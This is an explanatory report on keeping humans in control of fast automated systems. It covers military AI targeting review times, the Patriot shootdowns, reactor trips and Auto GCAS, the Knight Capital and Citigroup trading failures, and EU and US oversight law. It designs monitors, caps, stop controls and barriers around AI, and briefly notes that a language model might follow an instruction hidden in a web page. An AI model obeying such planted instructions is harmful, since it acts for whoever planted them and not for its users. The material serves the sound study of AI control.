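The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

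The officers were anonymous, and the military has not released records showing how long reviews took, so we can't tell how many officers worked this way. The military's reply mostly describes the rules, and 20-second checks could have been common even if the rules required longer ones.

### Does a thousand strikes a day leave 86 seconds per decision?

Summers (2026) writes in War on the Rocks that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure is the average time between strikes. It equals the time available per decision only if a single team reviews all the targets one at a time within those 24 hours.

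Military headquarters have many people working in parallel. The next table shows how much the answer depends on their number, assuming that one team works on each target and that the teams work around the clock. The second column uses the first day's pace, and the third uses the average over the first 38 days, about 342 targets a day.

| Teams reviewing in parallel | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
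|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |

Staff had also prepared some targets long before the war, as they seem to have done with the compound in Minab. The total review time for these targets might be many hours spread over years, but any review done before a school opened could not have taken it into account.

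Other factors make the true time shorter. The figure includes only strikes that went ahead, but reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If a single commander has to approve every strike, adding analysts does not give that commander more time. Two commanders on alternating 12-hour shifts would each approve 500 strikes, still one every 86 seconds.

The size of the staff matters too. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that applied to the older cell, its analysis was equivalent to about 60 people working full time. Even if Maven did all of the gathering, 20 people would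 have a third as much time to think about each target. The estimate is rough because Cukor was not describing that cell, but it shows how software that removes most of the drudgery could also reduce the human judgment applied to each target.

To find the true review time, an investigator would need the following records for each target, including those that reviewers rejected:

- when staff first listed it, and the date of the newest evidence they had
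- when each reviewer opened the file, how long they worked on it and which evidence they viewed
- how many other targets the same person handled that day
- whether the reviewer changed or refused the recommendation, and why

The investigator should separate fixed targets from moving ones and report the shortest reviews as well as the average, because an average of 30 minutes could include hundreds of 20-second approvals. Maven puts most of the steps in one program, so the military may already have much of this information.

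### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is an example of a weapon that can act under supervision when its crew has little time to decide. Its radar tracks approaching objects, and its computer classifies them as missiles or aircraft. Depending on the mode, either the crew launches the interceptors or the system launches them automatically while the crew watches.

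In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working. The battery also had poor links to other units that could have told its operators more about what they were tracking. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

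In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers to be ready but had not given an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the system's software. It also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, so a very small error rate was enough to kill three people.

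The minute that the battery crew had in the Tornado case differed from Summers's 86 seconds because the crew could not safely take longer. If the track had been a missile, waiting could have killed the people at the battery. Nobody faces that deadline when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. A commander can postpone such a strike until someone obtains a new photograph, though this slows the campaign somewhat.

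The Patriot crew and the reviewers in Minab also both seem to have lacked information that contradicted what they were shown, and having a veto did not give them that information.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon regulates weapons like the Patriot through Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012. The current version, from 2023, requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

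The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Such a requirement would conflict with its rules for acquiring weapons that select targets without further human intervention. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe what the military does, but it goes further than the directive's wording.

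The directive covers weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. It therefore applies to a missile fired at coordinates from Maven, but not to the Maven software that proposed them.

Congress may close this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon set rules for AI that supports or recommends decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's version would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS notes that it does not define them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should itself count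 as a weapon system.

Reports differ on whether the Pentagon has already weakened its policy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said in March that a January memo on AI had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. But Lyngaas reported in May that the 2023 directive was still in effect.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. He gave the example of an interceptor in space that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch (exchange quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55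 Billion Bet on Future War*). Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and there seems to be no public sign of a revised text.

### The case for keeping human approval

The best argument for human approval is that no targeting database includes some of what matters in a strike. Summers describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. Suppose intelligence finds an enemy commander in a house near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is secretly discussing a ceasefire, and killing him would end the talks. He is also about to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. No formula determines whether to strike, so a person has to decide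 and be accountable for the decision.

Approval also gives investigators someone to question. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators looking into the school strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. Officers who expect that question have a reason to be careful. Gallego also argues that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Military staff may also be better than most people at resisting bad advice, as the West Point cadets were.

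All of this depends on the officer knowing about the ceasefire talks and having time to think about them. Requiring a signature makes the officer responsible but doesn't provide that information or time.

### The case that approval has become a formality

Witnesses at a US House of Representatives hearing warned that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They included researchers and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on 16 September 2026.

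Besides the lack of time, they point out that software decides what the officer sees, a problem Summers calls the "triage trap". An officer might study ten suggested targets carefully without learning which reports the summaries left out, and more time with the same screen would not reveal them. Hill and Gerras expect officers who run short of time to approve recommendations in bundles.

The evidence for this position is suggestive but incomplete. The Lavender testimony describes one army, the laboratory experiments used people who were not choosing real targets, and nobody has published refusal rates for Maven. Even if approval is often a formality, people could disagree about how to respond. Human Rights Watch wants meaningful human control, which could require slower targeting, while someone who cares mainly about speed could argue for dropping the approval step.

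### The case for redesigning oversight

Summers accepts that armies can't keep reviewing targets as they do now at this tempo, but wants to use AI to improve the review. One AI would nominate targets, and another would act as a "red team", looking for legal, ethical and strategic reasons not to strike. It could retrieve similar past cases or flag that an attack would alarm an ally. Governments would agree in advance which judgments must stay with people.

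The school strike is a good argument for this approach. An AI that routinely compared new satellite images with old ones and searched public records for schools would have had a reasonable chance of flagging the compound. That would have given reviewers information they lacked and could not have found by studying the same file for longer.

Summers acknowledges several difficulties. Questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time it saved. People may defer to the AI that challenges a recommendation as readily as to the one that made it, and the two AIs could share blind spots, particularly if both rely on the same outdated database. Opaque systems also make it harder to learn from mistakes. A review of a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, so Summers wants any AI involved in targeting to leave a record that investigators can follow.

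The military could test the proposal on old target lists that contain known errors. It would compare officers working alone, officers with a challenger, and the challenger by itself, and count how many sound targets each rejected. No such results are public, so the case for redesign is promising but still largely unproven.

A challenger would also need enough people to resolve its objections. If it questioned one target in ten on a day with 1,000 strikes, and each objection took a team 30 minutes to resolve, the work would take 50 hours, which three teams working around the clock could handle. The other 900 strikes would go ahead largely because the challenger had found nothing wrong, and Summers expects governments will have to trust the technology more than they are now comfortable doing.

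## How can a system be kept safe when nobody approves each action?

For decades, engineers have let machines act alone when waiting for a person would be more dangerous than an occasional unnecessary action. The response to an overheating reactor or a fighter jet about to hit the ground can't wait, whereas a commander can usually postpone a strike on a building.

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when a measurement such as power or pressure passes a fixed limit. Control rods go into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, so the plant has to keep cooling it, but the operators have more time to work out what went wrong. At Arkansas Nuclear One, a trip protected the plant when its operators did not have time to intervene.

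The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in US fighter jets predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, climbs steeply and hands back control. *Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force article by Shapiro, describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn and fell from more than three miles up to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another jet, could only shout over the radio. The student was less than four seconds from death when the system pulled the jet up.

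According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its *Auto GCAS* page.

According to Shapiro, Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that kept taking control would endanger them and give them a reason to override it. Auto GCAS therefore acts only at the last moment, when a pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would already have pulled up.

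Reactor trips and Auto GCAS each have a narrow task and logic simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Each can also move to a known safe state, such as a shut-down reactor or a climbing jet. Nobody approves the trip or the climb when it happens, but people decided years earlier what should trigger it.

### Bounds on what a system can do

Many automatic systems lack some of these features, so designers put controls around them. The simplest control is a limit on the system's outputs. For example, a bank could let its fraud model hold a payment for up to 24 hours but never close an account. If separate software enforces the limit, the model can't exceed it, even if it fails badly.

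A bound stops extreme actions, but it lets through wrong actions of an ordinary size, such as a 24-hour hold on an honest customer's rent payment. It can also let through many actions that are acceptable individually but add up to an unacceptable total.

On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's trading desk in London had a hard limit on the size of an order for each stock, but none on the total. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field, which created an order for $444 billion spread over 349 stocks. The average was about $1.3 billion per stock, below the hard limit of $2 billion. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit on the total since 2013.

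The software also showed the trader 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Hard limits, which the trader could not override, stopped $255 billion of the order, and the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm.

That algorithm spread its sales over the day, and other controls suspended many of the orders while it ran. The trader noticed and cancelled everything 14 minutes after placing the order. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received. Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss would probably have been far larger if the algorithm had tried to sell everything at once.

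### How a cap buys time

A cap on speed limits how much a system can do before someone notices a fault. The number of actions that escape is

actions per minute × minutes needed to detect and stop the fault

| Actions per minute | Stopped after 1 minute | Stopped after 5 minutes | Stopped after 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 450 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |

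If the fault affects only one action in 20, 250 of the 5,000 actions in the five-minute column are wrong. A designer can also start from the harm an organisation can tolerate. If a bank can put right 50 wrongly blocked cards and needs five minutes to detect a fault, it should cap the model at ten blocks a minute.

Caps also slow down correct work. An agent updating 20,000 support tickets needs 20 minutes at 1,000 a minute, but more than 33 hours at ten a minute. For this reason, the IET article on AI that takes actions suggests tighter caps for actions that have more impact or are harder to reverse, such as payments and deletions.

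A cap on the total number of actions limits the damage even if nobody notices a fault. For example, the agent could stop after 500 tickets until a person has checked some of them, so at most 500 tickets would be affected before the check. A cap on speed alone doesn't set such a limit, because wrong actions keep accumulating, only more slowly.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the American trading firm Knight Capital had set a limit that could have stopped its worst failure, but had not connected it to anything. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

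Knight used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran this software, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had code for a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that feature on.

When trading began on 1 August, orders meant for the new code activated the old feature on the eighth server. The old feature no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after filling the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

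The unwanted shares built up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but reaching the limit did not stop new orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within a second. Only an automatic stop could have reacted that quickly.

Knight relied on people to watch its positions instead. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell what was causing them. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

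The technology team then tried to find the fault while the software was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old feature on those servers too.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a new system first handles a small part of the work, and its owner gives it more as evidence of its safety grows. This catches common faults while they can do little harm. Knight would probably have found the fault if it had sent a few small orders through each server and checked the results.

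Knight installed its code in stages, a few servers at a time. But the stock exchange programme the code was for did not start until 1 August, so the early stages involved no live orders of the kind that set off the fault. A staged release works only if each stage exposes the system to real work and lasts long enough for someone to examine the results.

Staged release often misses rare faults. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic climbs in testing without a failure, so if the tests resembled real flying, its failure rate was probably below about one in 550. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

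Testers tried an experimental missile-evading AI in simulation, then on a modified F-16 at more than 100 test points, according to Army Recognition. Even 100 independent trials without a failure could only rule out a failure rate above about 3%. A staged release also can't reveal problems that appear only at full scale or after conditions change.

### An independent monitor

The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its software with the orders entering it. Such a control is an independent monitor, a simple device that checks a complex system and can override it. The monitor would not have needed any information about the old code. If a customer orders 1,000 shares and the software has already bought 1,000, the monitor blocks any further purchase.

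A monitor also has to act early enough for its response to take effect. Suppose a tank may burst at a pressure of 100 bar, the pressure can rise by at most 2 bar a second, and the relief valve takes three seconds to open. The monitor has to trigger the valve at or below

100 − (2 × 3) = 94 bar

A lower setting leaves more margin but causes more unnecessary releases. With a higher setting, the valve may open too late.

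A monitor like this catches faults that nobody foresaw, because it reacts to the pressure whatever the cause. But it misses any danger it doesn't measure, such as a corroded pipe. If it relies on the same sensor as the controller, a fault in that sensor can cause both to make the same error, so the monitor needs its own sensor.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

An automatic pause briefly stops a system when its behaviour or surroundings become unusual. The best-known example comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reported on their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes their account and adds an analysis of trading records.

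At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a large fund started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. The fund's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold more when others traded more, even as the price fell.

The E-mini lost 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, waiting orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds to prevent a cascade of falling prices. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

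The regulators' account of those five seconds is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, although one recovery doesn't prove it. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared, according to the passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The recovery also didn't depend on the fund stopping its sales. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

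CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, also credits the pause, though it has an interest in defending its own safeguard. It disputes the emphasis on the fund, which made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-speed traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, and they recommend using short pauses more widely.

The pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from ordinary customers, some of whom had left standing instructions to sell if the price fell.

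Pauses also can't stop prices from falling for a good reason. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, and each time US stock markets halted trading for 15 minutes. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But on one of those days the index fell further after trading resumed, and on another it closed down 12%.

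A pause helps only if something changes during it. The five-second pause in 2010 gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. An AI agent that has misunderstood an instruction will probably make the same mistake after five seconds, so its pause has to last until a person or another program has looked at the problem.

### Undoing actions and stopping midway

Reversible actions limit the harm from mistakes that people notice late. An agent could move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, and a bank could hold a payment instead of refusing it. The period for undoing an action has to be longer than the time it takes to discover a mistake. If the folder empties after seven days and staff check it once a month, many deletions will be permanent before anyone sees them.

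Undoing actions also has to be quick. If 5,000 wrong changes get through and a person needs two minutes to reverse each one, the repair takes about 167 hours, so the system needs a way to reverse a whole batch at once. Even then, some of the harm may already be done, as with a wrongly blocked card.

A stop control lets a person halt a system in the middle of a task. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. The European markets regulator, ESMA, adds that a single decision should be enough to withdraw them all. Such a control would have limited Knight's losses, but the firm would still have owned everything it had already bought.

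Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, and someone stops it after 6,000. If it deletes each old record as it goes, the company has two incomplete databases. If it copies all the records first and deletes the old ones only after the copies have been checked, a person can stop it during the copying without losing any records.

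A stop control should cut off the system's access rather than send it a request, which it might misinterpret or fail to follow. People also need to know when to use it. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The IET article recommends a "safe mode", in which an AI can still draft and summarise but can't act, and advises organisations to practise switching to it.

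### Do these controls work for learned AI?

Engineers wrote the rules for reactor trips and Auto GCAS, so they could examine each one. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training data, and nobody can list all the ways it might fail. A language model, for example, might follow an instruction hidden in a web page or competently solve the wrong problem.

This matters less when the danger depends on a quantity. A limit on pressure, insulin or money works the same way whether the fault lies in a valve, a line of code or a neural network. Reynolds described limits of this kind for neural networks in factories on LessWrong, and a factory can enforce them without understanding the network.

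Limits on quantities are much less useful when the danger depends on what an action means. If a company lets an agent send up to 20 emails an hour, the agent can send a patient's medical record to the wrong person and stay well within the limit. Recognising the mistake requires understanding the email. Another AI might do that, as Claude Code's check does for commands, but the company would then be relying on a learned system again.

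The safe state may also be unclear. If a bank switches off its fraud model, it has to choose between letting every payment through and blocking them all, and either could do serious harm. Stopping an insulin pump is safe only for a limited time. For each task, the designer has to decide in advance what should happen when the AI stops, and sometimes the best option is to switch to a simpler program that does the job less well.

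### The barrier around the AI

Nuclear engineers argue that AI can be used without proof that it is reliable. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggest combining AI with the simplest possible technology, so that the AI's unknown failures can't cause harm. They also want several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends entirely on one.

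Bye (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, which studies people and technology in nuclear plants. Bye argues that if designers restrict an AI's inputs and outputs, they can test it for its intended use. If it still fails, conventional safety systems limit the consequences. The plant's owner can then base the claim that the plant is safe on those systems and not on the AI.

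The argument matters because the gap in reliability is so large. Bye contrasts AI engineers, who might be satisfied with 94% correct answers, with nuclear control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. When an AI works with a barrier around it,

chance of harm = chance that the AI fails × chance that the barrier then fails too

If an AI is wrong 6% of the time, the barrier has to stop all but about one in 60,000 of its errors to reduce the chance of harm to one in a million. That is demanding, but engineers can test a barrier such as a pressure valve far more thoroughly than they can test a language model.

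Even a rate of one harmful failure per million decisions may be too high for a fast system. At 1,000 decisions a minute, that rate would mean a harmful failure about every 17 hours.

The AI can also make its own barrier fail more often by increasing how often that barrier is needed. In the regulators' example, an AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbines. The turbines then shut down unexpectedly more often, which trips the reactor more often. If the protection system fails once in 10,000 uses, using it ten times as often leads to ten times as many failures. Staff who checked only whether the AI could send commands to the reactor would miss this risk.

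The argument fails where no barrier can prevent the harm. The regulators accept that conventional technology can't always intervene effectively, and that the consequences of failure may be too serious to justify using AI at all. Outside nuclear plants, a leaked document can't be recalled, and limiting the number of missile strikes isn't enough when even one strike on a school is unacceptable. The remaining options are to have a person review the action with enough time and information, to narrow the AI's task until a barrier is possible, or to keep the AI out of the decision.

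The argument therefore seems strong for machinery, where physics often sets clear limits, and weak for a software agent with broad access to a company's systems. The agent's owner can strengthen the argument by removing permissions the agent does not need.

### What people still do

People still have to set the limits, which takes more judgment than installing them. They have to decide how many wrongly blocked cards are acceptable at a bank, or how many unnecessary shutdowns are acceptable at a power station. They can take weeks over these decisions and consult customers, engineers and lawyers, which isn't possible while a buyer waits at the till.

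They also have to check samples of the system's work. If 1% of its actions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error, whether the system takes 100,000 actions a day or ten million. At two minutes each, the checks take ten hours, and reviewers can spend longer on difficult cases because the actions have already been taken.

Samples are much worse at finding rare errors. If only 0.1% of actions are wrong, the same sample has a 26% chance of including one. Auditors should therefore review the largest and most unusual actions as well as the random sample.

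Investigating small failures can also prevent large ones. In October 2011, ten months before its trading collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

Finally, people decide when to widen the limits. Citigroup raised the level of one automatic control when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic. It did not review whether the new level was still effective before the mistaken order two years later. An expiry date on the change would have forced someone to review it.

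Wider limits should also depend on evidence. If a bank raises its fraud model's cap from ten blocks a minute to 100 and still needs five minutes to detect a fault, the model could make 500 wrong blocks in that time instead of 50. The bank can keep the number at 50 if it first learns to detect and stop a fault within 30 seconds.

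## What do laws and regulators require of the human?

Some rules treat AI that advises differently from AI that acts. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that select their own targets but not software that recommends targets. The guidance for industrial plants recommends more caution with active AI than with passive AI. Laws on personal data, high-risk AI and medical devices make other distinctions, and each gives the person a different job.

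### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee take the final step. For example, a lender could buy a credit score from an agency and have a clerk refuse the loan. The agency could then say that it only gave advice, and the lender could say that a person decided.

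In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), often called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected the German credit agency SCHUFA's argument that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them.

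The Court held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and a German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Producing the score is therefore an automated decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The clerk doesn't change this, because the clerk becomes involved only after the score has been produced.

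The Court also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its score. The lender generally couldn't explain the score either, because it doesn't have the information.

So a recommendation can legally count as a decision, depending on what people do with it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal affairs site, points out that this part of the judgment rests on a factual finding about lenders' behaviour. The same score might not count as a decision if lenders treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

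How often people follow a score is an imperfect test of whether they really decide, for the same reason that a low override rate is. To show that its staff really decide, a lender would need evidence of how they act when a score is misleading.

The judgment's reach is also unclear. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because organisations often use both to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. But the argument about a gap in people's rights is weaker when a bank calculates its own score, because the bank then has the information to explain the result.

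### Human review after an automated decision

Article 22 allows an organisation to make an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The regulation mentions fraud monitoring as something such a law could authorise. In all three cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

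The GDPR therefore lets a system act first and a human step in afterwards, which suits fast decisions. Manheim and Homewood class this kind of appeal as remedial oversight. If a bank's software blocks 1,000 payments a day and an analyst needs two minutes to approve each block, approving them all takes 33 hours. If 30 customers contest the blocks, the bank could instead spend 20 minutes on each complaint and finish in 10 hours. The analyst would also hear from the customer, who may have information that the model lacked.

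An appeal helps only people who know about the decision and have time to contest it. It also can't undo harm, such as a missed train. Article 22 does not set a minimum standard for the review, so a reviewer who looks at the same score and repeats the same answer might satisfy its wording.

The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a draft compromise among EU governments appeared to drop the proposed rewrite.

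### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, applies its oversight rule to "high-risk" systems whether they advise or act. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring. The credit-scoring entry excludes software that detects financial fraud, so it would not make the bank's fraud model high-risk.

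The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires designs that people can "effectively" oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
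- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match a high-risk system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve each action, so having someone monitor the system and intervene when needed could be enough. It sets no minimum time for an override. On a strict reading, nobody can effectively oversee a high-risk system that acts within milliseconds. A looser reading, which fits the wording about autonomy better, would accept a stop button and a way to reverse actions later.

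Few laws name automation bias, but Article 14 does, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations. Awareness of the bias is a weak defence against it. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message knew that the message alone was not enough evidence. A screen that shows contrary evidence next to the recommendation would probably help more than a paragraph about bias in the manual.

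Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose the software makes 100 wrong matches and each reviewer would reject 60 of them. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 16 wrong matches. But a lookalike who fools one reviewer will often fool the other, so the number would probably be between 16 and 40. Requiring two confirmations also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of these, together they would reject 19% if their mistakes were unrelated, and slightly more if their mistakes rarely overlapped.

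EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. These are among the uses where a wrong match could do the most damage, such as by leading to an arrest.

None of Article 14 applies yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators. A system on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

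The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, and the regulation states that they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 14 still requires high-risk systems to be understandable to the people overseeing them, but the weaker training duty gives less assurance that a particular overseer understands them.

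The Commission must add requirements for AI in machinery to the EU's machinery law. These will reflect the requirements in the AI Act and should apply by 2 August 2028. Many of the systems that most clearly act, such as factory robots, will therefore get their detailed oversight rules from product safety law.

### Medical software that advises clinicians

US law asks whether software that advises clinicians is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, and the manufacturer may need the agency's permission to sell it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempted some of this software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria, set out in a transcript of the guidance, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026):

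1. It does not process medical images, signals from tests or sensors, or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

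Much software that only advises fails the first criterion. The FDA treats a single glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but it treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that uses those readings to suggest an insulin dose is therefore a device, even if it isn't connected to a pump. Software that advises patients fails the third criterion, because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

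The fourth criterion matters most for oversight, because the clinician's check takes the place of the regulator's. If software recommends an antibiotic and shows the symptoms, earlier prescriptions and guideline behind the recommendation, a doctor can see that it didn't account for an allergy. If it shows only the name of a drug, the doctor has to trust it or work out the treatment from scratch. Exempting such software would leave patients without a proper check by either the agency or the doctor.

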